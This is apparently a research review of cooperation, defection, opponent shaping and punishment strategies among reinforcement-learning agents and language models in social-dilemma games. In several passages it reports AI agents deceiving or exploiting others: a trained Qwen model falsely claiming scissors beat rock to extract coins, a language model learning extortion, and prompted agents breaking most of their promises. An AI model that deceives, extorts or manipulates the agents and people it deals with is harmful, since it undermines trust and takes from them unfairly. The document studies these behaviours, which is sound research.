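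This kind of exploitation barely counts as conflict as defined at the start, but the same skill causes real conflict when both sides have it and misjudge each other. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 points in a crash, and a driver who swerves while the other drives on loses 1. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. Each drove straight on to teach the other to swerve, and neither had allowed for an opponent doing the same. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and attributes it to LOLA's assumption that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Pairs of M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 in Chicken. They had started training with naive partners, which Lu and colleagues gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents, so neither had to rely on a false assumption about the other.

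### Training language models on social dilemmas

Language models learn habits from human writing that might protect them from the drift to defection in these games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The researchers used a common reinforcement learning method that compares the reward from each game with the average of a group of similar games and makes above-average play more likely. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they hid the name of the game and called the moves A and B. All the models began with higher scores than mutual defection would give, but their scores fell to that level during training.

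The same thing happened in two bargaining games. In one, Trust-and-Split, each player gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. They do best over time by being honest and letting whoever values the coins more take them all. The trained agents were honest about their hands, but each then demanded every coin.

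Each model played against itself in these runs, so sharing weights didn't prevent defection. The learning rule credited each player only with its own reward, and the slope argument applies to copies of one model as well as to different models. Changing the reward made a large difference. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on their own reward got 27.5 points a round each when paired with each other, while agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards got 49.9, almost the maximum. The method was otherwise the same, so this is a fairly clean test of the reward's effect. But when the two kinds were paired, the cooperative agents got 17.5 and the selfish ones 50.6.

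An agent trained this way can also learn to exploit a specific model. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's much larger open-weight model, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model was winning. In some games it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved more coins, and the larger model accepted this. GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, could be exploited too, in a single run. Both targets are now old, and neither could learn from being cheated in earlier games, so the experiment mostly measures the advantage of being the only agent that adapts.

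LOLA's calculations are too expensive for a large language model. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, a cheaper form of opponent shaping. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average play. Ordinary training reinforces the first agent's action at time *t* in proportion to its own advantage, *A*¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

*A*¹ₜ + βγ*A*²ₜ Σₖ₌₀ᵗ⁻¹ γᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*¹ₖ,

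where *A*²ₜ is the other agent's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term, and the sum adds up how well the first agent has done so far, counting recent rounds most. If it has done well, training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has done badly, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The formula thus builds reciprocity into the update.

With this term, Qwen agents averaged 2.96 points a round against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 1.0 without it. In Trust-and-Split, they scored 41.6 each in self-play and lost narrowly to selfish agents, 26.2 to 30.0. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish learner against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner found no way to exploit it and began to cooperate. However, the Advantage Alignment agents took somewhat more than half from partners that cooperated unconditionally.

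The method is still unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text. Training also requires knowing both agents' rewards. A developer that trains both agents has this information, but rival companies would have to share it.

### Language models that shape each other

Language models can learn extortion too. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the approach behind M-FOS to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The model chose each move by producing a single word fragment, without messages or written reasoning. A naive learner updated its weights after every 20-round game. The shaper, built on the same base model, updated only after five such games, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. It could therefore learn how its play in one game affected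 the naive learner's behaviour in the next.

Two naive learners ended up defecting against each other and got 1 point a round each. Against a naive learner, the shaper got 3.96 points a round and the learner got 0.10, though the learner could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper's score is higher than the fixed extortion strategies of Press and Dyson could achieve. The shaper first cooperated often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. It took longer to get opponents to cooperate if they started out less cooperative, but those opponents scored hardly any better in the end.

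Shaping could also help both sides. In Stag Hunt, 90% of runs with two naive learners settled on the safe but poorer outcome, and the average score was 1.30. With one shaper, both players averaged 3.96. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper led its opponent to mutual cooperation once the experimenters had changed the shaper's own payoffs so that this outcome gave it the highest payoff. Whether a shaper exploits or cooperates therefore depends on the game and on what the shaper is rewarded for.

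Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current game, but this didn't make it a successful shaper, so short-term memory can't be the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the shaper's longer learning horizon from that of its memory of earlier games, since the shaper had both.

Most deployed language-model agents keep the same weights while they work, so a rival can't shape them in this way during a negotiation. The risk would return if a developer trained the next version on records of those negotiations. An agent can still adapt to its partner through its context alone, and this also affects cooperation.

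### Cooperation from working out who the partner is

Meulemans and colleagues suggest how selfish shaping can lead to cooperation. Against a naive learner, the best policy is to extort. But when two extorters meet, each pressures the other to cooperate more, and both move towards full cooperation. The population needs both naive learners, which give agents a reason to learn extortion, and other shapers, which then turn that extortion into cooperation.

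Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that the same process can occur without any special shaping rule. They trained small recurrent networks, which carry a memory of the whole game, on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies defined by five randomly chosen probabilities. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they had to work it out from the moves. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms tried.

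Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when the experimenters removed the fixed strategies, and also when they kept them but told each agent at the start who its partner was. Weis and colleagues argue that in the second case, an agent that already knows its partner has no need to learn how to adapt during the game. An agent that doesn't adapt can't be extorted, so the pressure that leads to cooperation never builds up.

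Weis and colleagues tested each step of this chain separately. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its partner within a game and find the best reply. They froze that agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort it. Then they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative, first within each game and then, as their weights changed, from one game to the next. This last stage was reliable only with the algorithm the researchers had designed for the purpose. With a standard algorithm, some pairs moved towards cooperation and later fell back into defection.

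Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they already adapt to what is in their context and train on varied tasks. But not every kind of variety among partners is enough. Piche and colleagues also had their language models play against stored earlier versions of themselves, and without the Advantage Alignment term, the models still ended up playing greedily in every run. Earlier versions of one model probably differ much less from each other than randomly chosen strategies do.

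## Can the threat of punishment keep learning agents cooperative?

Learning agents sometimes discover tit-for-tat by themselves, but a designer can also build in the threat of punishment. The agent then has a cooperative policy, a test for whether its partner is cooperating, and a punishment for partners that fail the test. Such agents have maintained cooperation in several games. They do badly when the test fails a partner that is cooperating, or when the two agents disagree about what cooperation requires.

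### Agreeing, watching and punishing

In 2020, Clifton sketched a framework that covers several methods of this kind. Two parties simulate how different pairs of policies would do and bargain over which pair to deploy. They settle on a welfare function *w*, a formula that scores outcomes for both parties together. The cooperative policies, *c*₁ and *c*₂, are the pair that maximises it:

(*c*₁, *c*₂) = argmax *w*(π₁, π₂).

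Each agent then follows its cooperative policy until a switching rule makes it punish. The rule takes what the agent has observed so far and returns 1 for "switch" or 0 for "stay". Clifton gives three examples, shown here for the first agent. The notation 1[…] means 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

| What the agent watches | When it switches | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actions | The partner's action in situation *s* differs from the cooperative one | 1[π₂(*s*) ≠ *c*₂(*s*)] |
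| Its own rewards | Its average reward is more than a margin κ below what cooperation should bring | 1[(1/*t*) Σ*r*₁ < *V*₁(*c*₁, *c*₂) − κ] |
| A trained detector | The estimated probability that the partner is cooperating, given the history *H*, is below 1 − δ | 1[P(*c*₂ given *H*) < 1 − δ] |

The harshest punishment is to minimise the partner's reward forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it means defecting in every round after the partner defects. Two players using grim trigger are in equilibrium if each can see the other's moves with certainty and both care enough about the future. With the usual payoffs, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) to a player, where γ is the discount factor. Defecting brings 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.96, cooperation is worth 75 and defection 29, and cooperation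 is at least as good whenever γ is 0.5 or more. Neither player then gains by defecting, so neither has to carry out the threat.

Grim trigger becomes dangerous when agents can't be certain what the other did. Suppose each agent misreads the other's cooperation as defection once in a hundred rounds. The chance of at least one misreading in a given round is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, so the first comes after about 50 rounds on average. Only 13% of pairs are still cooperating after 100 rounds. The rest are punishing each other for a defection that never happened. Over 1,000 rounds, the average score is about 1.1 points a round, compared with 3 for unbroken cooperation. Making misreadings a hundred times rarer only delays the first one to about round 5,000 on average.

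### What forgiveness costs

Tit-for-tat punishes for only one round, but it also copies mistakes. If A wrongly believes that B defected, A defects in the next round, B copies this a round later, and they keep taking turns defecting. Another error may restore cooperation or lead both to defect every round. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes and averages 2.25 points, the same as if both players chose by coin toss. A lower error rate delays this but doesn't change the long-run average. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) traces the finding that arbitrarily small error rates ruin tit-for-tat to a 1985 paper by Molander.

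More forgiving strategies recover from mistakes, but partners can exploit some of them. The table gives long-run averages with the usual payoffs. Generous tit-for-tat ignores a defection with some probability, here one third. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches otherwise.

| Strategy | Two copies after one mistake | A way to cheat | Cheat's average | Victim's average |
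|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Defect forever | Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Take turns defecting | Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Carry on cooperating | Defect every other round | 4 | 1.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Usually recover within a few rounds | Always defect | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Both defect once, then cooperate | Always defect | 3 | 0.5 |

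Generous tit-for-tat, which ignores each defection with probability one third, looks like the best compromise here. Two copies that misread each other once in a hundred rounds still cooperate 98% of the time. If it ignored defections with a probability *q* higher than one third, a patient partner could defect every other round and average (5 + 3*q*)/2 points, more than the 3 it gets by cooperating.

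These results depend on details of the game. According to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), win-stay-lose-shift corrects errors when both players move at once but not when they take turns. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) derives a strategy that recovers from mistaken moves, but its main results assume that both players see their payoffs correctly.

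### Testing the three switching rules

In games like the Coin Game, an agent first has to learn how to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, trained two policies by having agents play against each other. Agents rewarded for the sum of both scores learned a cooperative policy, and agents rewarded only for their own score learned a selfish one, which served as the punishment.

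Their agent, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), watches its partner's actions and punishes only profitable departures from the cooperative policy. When the partner departs from that policy, amTFT simulates the game with and without the action and adds the partner's estimated gain to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, amTFT plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation. The table compares amTFT with simpler strategies in the Coin Game.

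| Strategy | Score against a copy | Score against a defector, relative to two defectors | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Grim trigger did no better than constant defection because it treated every departure from its own cooperative policy as defection, even a harmless one such as taking a different route to the same coin. The strategies used the same trained policies, so differences in skill can't explain the result. But amTFT both judges actions by their value and forgives, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two features. Forgiveness also lets a partner that always defects exploit amTFT again after each punishment.

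An agent that can't see what its partner does has to rely on its own rewards to judge whether the partner is cooperating. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tested this in a game where two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 point and mature fish 3, and the fish mature as they swim across, so cooperating means leaving young fish for the other side. The agent simulates many games with cooperative and selfish partners, then sets a threshold near the bottom of the range of scores from cooperation. It plays selfishly whenever its total is below the threshold. Raising the threshold catches more defectors but causes more false alarms. In this game, the agents cooperated with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

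The reward rule reacts slowly when rewards depend on luck. In a modified version of the video game Pong, scoring gives an agent 1 point and takes 2 from its opponent, so the pair does best if nobody scores. The reward rule worked about as well as amTFT in this version. Peysakhovich and Lerer then replaced the 2-point loss with a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points. Against defectors, agents using the reward rule scored 12.2 points less than a defector would get against another defector, compared with 3.1 less for amTFT. Partners also did better by defecting against these agents than by cooperating with them. The average harm from each defection was unchanged, so the difference came from noisier evidence. The reward rule's guarantees hold only in the long run, and these games lasted 1,000 steps.

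Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, trained a neural network as a detector, using examples of cooperative and selfish play. It learned to estimate how cooperative a partner was, even for partners in between. Their agent mixes its cooperative and selfish policies to be slightly more cooperative than its partner seems to be, rather than switching abruptly to punishment. Pairs that both started out defecting reached full cooperation, but the detector became less accurate when a partner changed its policy often.

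### Was it an accident?

A more sophisticated detector would estimate what the partner meant to do. Suppose each move comes out wrong with probability ε, and A initially believes that B will try to cooperate with probability *p*. If A then sees B defect, Bayes' rule implies that the defection is more likely to be accidental than deliberate only if *p* > 1 − ε. With a 5% error rate, A must have been more than 95% sure that B would try to cooperate.

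Mahadew and Shock built agents that estimate their partner's intentions over several rounds while learning how the partner responds. Against tit-for-tat, these agents did better than similar ones that took every move at face value. Two agents that both estimated intentions also cooperated more than the simpler pair when the error rate was 5%. But between 10% and 15%, their rate of mutual cooperation collapsed to 0.25, below that of the simpler pair. One agent's mistaken retaliation gave the other good reason to expect hostility, and the other's response then confirmed the first agent's suspicion.

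Agents that can talk can also explain themselves. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B played 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in which 10% of moves were reversed. Without messages, agents told only to maximise their own payoff retaliated harshly, and returned to cooperation after mutual defection with probability 0.09. That probability rose to 0.22 when they could send messages. The model and the game stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of communication well. But agents instructed to deceive used messages to promise cooperation, and broke 84% of those promises.

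### Punishing each other for being fair

Two agents can end up punishing each other even if they see every move correctly. Suppose A and B must agree on one of two outcomes, or both get nothing. Outcome X is worth 8 to A and 4 to B, and outcome Y is worth 5 to each. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists four common welfare functions, which do not all rank X and Y the same way.

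| Welfare function | What it scores | X | Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of the gains | 12 | 10 | X |
| Egalitarian | Smaller of the gains | 4 | 5 | Y |
| Nash | Product of the gains | 32 | 25 | X |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | How far the ratio of gains is from the ratio of the most each could get (lower is better) | 0.4 | 0.6 | X |

All four are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names makes no difference. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a developer training a single agent never has to choose between the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, because both reduce to maximising that agent's reward.

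Now suppose A's developer trained it to maximise the sum, and B's developer trained it to maximise the smaller share. A plays its part in X and B plays its part in Y. To A, B appears to be taking an extra point and making A lose 3. To B, A appears to be taking 8 when its fair share is 5. This triggers each agent's switching rule, and if both use grim trigger, they punish each other forever.

Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and they tested it by pairing agents that had trained separately. These pairs cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In another game, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Agents trained with LOLA, the opponent-shaping rule, settled on different composers in different training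 runs, so agents from separate runs often failed to match.

The researchers also designed a Coin Game with two kinds of coin. Players can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, which gives the highest total reward but favours one player. Each player can also collect disagreement coins of its own colour without the other's help. An inequality-averse agent accepts that the disadvantaged player will sometimes take a disagreement coin, while an agent that maximises the total reward treats this as defection. The table shows how well pairs of amTFT agents did, where 1 is the best result under one of the two standards and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

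| One player's standard (rows), the other's (columns) | Sum | Less inequality | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The learning method was the same throughout, so the fall to 0.12 comes from the clash between welfare functions. Swapping the two players' standards raised the score to 0.92, probably because each agent's standard then favoured its partner, so neither saw anything to punish. Different ideas of fairness may therefore be harmful mainly when each agent holds the one that benefits itself, and owners would probably choose such standards for their agents if they could.

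### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

The agents marked "either" in the table accept both standards. If the partner seems to be following the other standard, the agent picks again at random between the two, and it punishes only behaviour that neither standard allows. This prevented most of the failures, but a flexible agent gives way to a stubborn one. As in a game of Chicken, owners who expect to meet flexible agents therefore have a reason to deploy stubborn ones, and if everybody does so, the agents clash again.

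Stastny and colleagues prove that agents can't fully escape this trade-off. Suppose the policies behind X and Y are both equilibria. Then A can't get more than 5 by playing its part in X against a partner that plays Y, because otherwise A would have had a reason to abandon Y. Likewise, B can't get more than 4. Any agent that reliably does better against the other standard must be using a policy that someone can exploit. This is true even if the agents can talk to each other.

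They also prove that harsh punishment can keep both players' payoffs low permanently. In the composer game, the first player punishes the second by insisting on Bach, which limits the second to at most 1 point. The second punishes the first by insisting on Stravinsky, which limits the first to at most 2. When both do this, each gets nothing in every round.

Later studies suggest that agents still have difficulty when their positions are unequal. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learners that lose reward when scores are unequal. In one example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, one suspect's prior conviction adds five years to any sentence. An agent that compares raw sentences sees unfairness even when both suspects cooperate, and may defect to narrow the gap. The paper's remedy is to compare how well each agent does within its own range of possible rewards,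 which led to cooperation sooner in unequal games.

Language models have similar trouble. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargained over road space for automated and human-driven vehicles, and their agreement rate differed by 29 percentage points depending on which side had a fairness objective. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that models reach agreements easily, but only 8.5% of a Claude model's results and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both efficient and fairly even. Poor bargaining could also produce such low rates, so they don't establish that the models disagree about fairness.

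### Unknown payoffs and more than two players

The framework assumes that both parties know each other's payoffs. If they don't, each can bluff. B could claim that Y is worth 8 to it instead of 5, raising Y's apparent total to 13, and sum-maximising agents would then choose Y. Even honest reports may not be comparable, because the scale of a reward is often arbitrary. If B's developer had multiplied all of B's rewards by ten, Y would have the higher sum, 55 to 48, but X would still have the higher Nash product. The reward rule avoids part of this problem because the agent watches only its own score, but its cooperative policy still comes from training on both agents' rewards.

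The framework also assumes two players, so punishment falls on the player who deserves it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested a four-player game in which agents either harvest apples or do the cleaning that keeps the apples growing. An agent that stops cleaning to punish a free-rider also hurts everyone else. When one deceptive agent joined three instructed not to take advantage of others, it scored 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them. Messages raised the group's total slightly, from 10.18 to 11.27, but the other three agents' scores fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each.

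## How do language models play games in which they can cooperate or defect?

Researchers can test a language model on a social dilemma by describing the payoffs in text and asking for a move. The results vary widely, mostly because the prompts differ. In studies from 2026, Google's Gemini 3 models nearly always defected, cooperated in more than half of all rounds, or settled close to the best joint outcome, depending on the study. Models tend to defect when they play a single round and are told to maximise their own points. Many cooperate far more when the game continues over more rounds, when the prompt explains what both sides could gain, or when it presents the game as a story instead of bare numbers.

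### Defection in a single round

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play four games against one another. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The games were:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing.
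- **Public Goods Game.** Three players each decide whether to pay one point into a pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, so a player who pays in a point gets only half a point of it back.
- **Traveller's Dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, which leads both down to 2.
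- **Trust Game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same moment whether to share the proceeds.

The researchers told every model to maximise its own total points. The newer models consistently defected in all four games, usually 100% of the time. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the Public Goods Game, where it kept its point about 80% of the time. Some of this cooperation may have been poor play, because GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one move was always better and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

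The models were instructed to play selfishly, so defecting was the right answer. The result shows that they can follow such an instruction competently, but not what they would do without it.

### What restores cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms to the games that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. The table gives results for mixed populations, in which every model meets every other. Scores are scaled so that 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replace lower-scoring ones.

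| Mechanism | How it works | Mixed population | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | Same players, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, simple | New partners each round, whose past games are visible | 32% | – |
| Reputation, detailed | The past games of those partners' partners are visible too | 23% | – |
| Mediation | Players may hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public | 70% | 100% |
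| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% | 100% |

A contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for anyone who delegates alone. The models themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators, and one well-designed proposal was often enough.

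With contracts, the models earned more in total but didn't always split it fairly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% on this scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

Repeating a game needs no outside enforcement, but how well it worked depended on the game. It recovered 89% of the possible gain in the Trust Game and 77% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 36% in the Traveller's Dilemma and 33% in the Public Goods Game. With three players, a player who punishes one of the others also hurts the third.

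The models handled reputation badly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, and more detailed records made things worse. In theory, detailed records should help, because they show whether a partner defected out of greed or to punish a defector.

The replacement results suggest that competition between selfish owners needn't destroy cooperation once a mechanism is in place. But the simulation included only six existing models and didn't allow anyone to train a new one to exploit the others.

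### Prompts that lead to cooperation

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that agents tend to cooperate if they have the opportunity. The paper tested Gemini Pro in two economic games. In one, agents bid for a resource, pay their bids and receive shares in proportion to them. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2, the equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but makes a profit of 0.9.

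Agents told to maximise their profit "for THIS round only" played their best response, and repeated play led to the equilibrium. Agents told instead to seek the highest total over several rounds changed their bids very slowly, and the outcome depended on their starting bids. With a third prompt, agents clearly cooperated and approached the best joint outcome. They were told that everyone would profit if all lowered their bids by the same factor, and were advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones.

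The table compares these prompts with the ones in *CoopEval*.

| Study | Goal | Rounds | Advice on cooperating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Own points | One | None | Newer models defect |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Own total | Unknown number | None | 59% of the possible gain |
| Yao and colleagues | Own profit this round | Several, but told to ignore later ones | None | Equilibrium |
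| Yao and colleagues | Own total | Several | None | Slow changes that depend on the start |
| Yao and colleagues | Own total | Ten | The gain and a strategy | Close to the best joint outcome |

Models defected in both studies when they had only the current round to consider. The choice of model probably isn't the main reason the results differed, since both studies used recent Gemini models, and these sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. Both studies also gave agents selfish goals throughout, so cooperation didn't require any concern for the other side. The conditions differed in how far ahead agents had to look and, in the bidding game, in whether they got advice that came close to describing tit-for-tat. That advice may have mattered more in the bidding game because an agent has to find the cooperative bid among countless possible ones, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperation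 is one of two moves.

Cooperation also faded as the end of the game approached. In the second game, agents choose how much to produce, and higher total output reduces the profit on each unit. Two agents started at the equilibrium of 5 units each and by round 5 had cut their output to 3.75 each, which maximized their combined profit. One of them raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in round 10 it chose the amount that was most profitable for itself given the other's output. Groups that could see only total output never settled into cooperation, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their profits.

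### Differences between models

Models given the same prompt can differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's example prompt lists the payoffs, the past moves and the number of rounds, but doesn't tell the model to maximise anything. This leaves more room for habits from training to affect the model's choices than the instructions in *CoopEval* do.

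The last of ten rounds is effectively a one-round game, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases up to round 9 and never in round 10. This is consistent with the defection of related models in *CoopEval* and with the decline in cooperation that Yao and colleagues saw. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end.

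These habits can change quickly from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Which company developed a model was a better predictor of cooperation than the model's size or reasoning ability. This suggests that training causes the differences, but we can't tell from this comparison which part of training is responsible.

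### Stories and bare numbers

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) disguises classic games as 1,535 new stories about AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. The story describes the outcomes in words, and the order in which each side prefers them makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model played both sides.

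Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, GPT-5.2 in 59% and Gemini 3 Flash in 18%. All three had consistently defected in *CoopEval*. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium 91% of the time on average, so differences in how the two studies ran their games don't fully explain the gap. However, the stories change several things at once, adding moral stakes and harm to third parties and removing the numerical payoffs.

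A further test kept the stories and added numerical payoffs. In Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, this lowered the share of best joint outcomes by 10.6 percentage points on average. The drop was concentrated in a few models, including the GPT-5 family, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed. Explicit payoffs therefore make some models more selfish, but they don't explain the whole gap between stories and games presented without a story.

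Smaller changes matter as well:

- *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends, rather than as business, raises cooperation by 31 percentage points. The estimate comes from reconstructed results of earlier work on three models.
- *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying all the payoffs by a constant changes how often models cooperate, although it leaves the game the same in theory.
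- *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compared strategies that models produced when asked to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Two neutral Claude 4.6 strategies always cooperated with each other, and two aggressive ones never did. Even aggressive strategies from Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 41% of the time.

An owner's choice of words can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

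Cobben and colleagues also added mechanisms to the games as extra text in the prompt. A trusted mediator that privately recommended moves raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62% to 93%, but contracts raised it by only 3 points. These contracts fixed players' moves in advance, whereas those in *CoopEval* paid players for cooperating. The contracts backfired in Chicken, where models that learned that the other driver would swerve often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

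### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Early studies had mixed results on how forgiving language models are toward a partner. Tewolde and colleagues report that one study found early models more forgiving than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which models often became unforgiving after a defection. The results became simpler with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

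In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o reason step by step in a one-round public goods game. Its cooperation fell from 96% with no extra steps to 33% with fifteen. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, cooperated 20% of the time. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners. Over the rounds, o1 became more cooperative and GPT-4o became less cooperative, and groups with more o1 agents cooperated less overall.

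There were exceptions even then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 of 100 trials without extended thinking and in 93 with it. DeepSeek-V3, which wasn't a reasoning model, cooperated in only 3 of 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game in which agents could pay to reward or punish each other, and gave them no goal. On average, o1-mini contributed 5.4 of 20 tokens a round and Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 12.6 at the high setting.

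By 2026, turning reasoning off no longer made the models in *CoopEval* cooperate. Gemini 3 Flash defected in single rounds with or without reasoning, and when the game was repeated it scored 63% with reasoning and 65% without. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, including those that answer immediately. Reasoning seems to help a model find the move that serves its apparent goal. That move is defection in a single round, but it may be cooperation when a mechanism rewards it.

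### How memory can undermine cooperation

Memory should help in repeated games, because an agent can't reward or punish moves it can't recall. Liu and colleagues tested this with seven open models and the same four types of game, played for up to 500 rounds. Copies of one model played together with the goal of maximizing long-term reward, and were told that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. The researchers varied how many past rounds each agent could see, from none to 80.

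Most models nearly always defected in the Public Goods and Trust Games when they could see no previous rounds. Cooperation usually rose sharply once they could see one or two. Histories longer than that reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while in the other ten it stayed at 95% or more. The table gives some examples.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
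|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama-4-Scout, Public Goods | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

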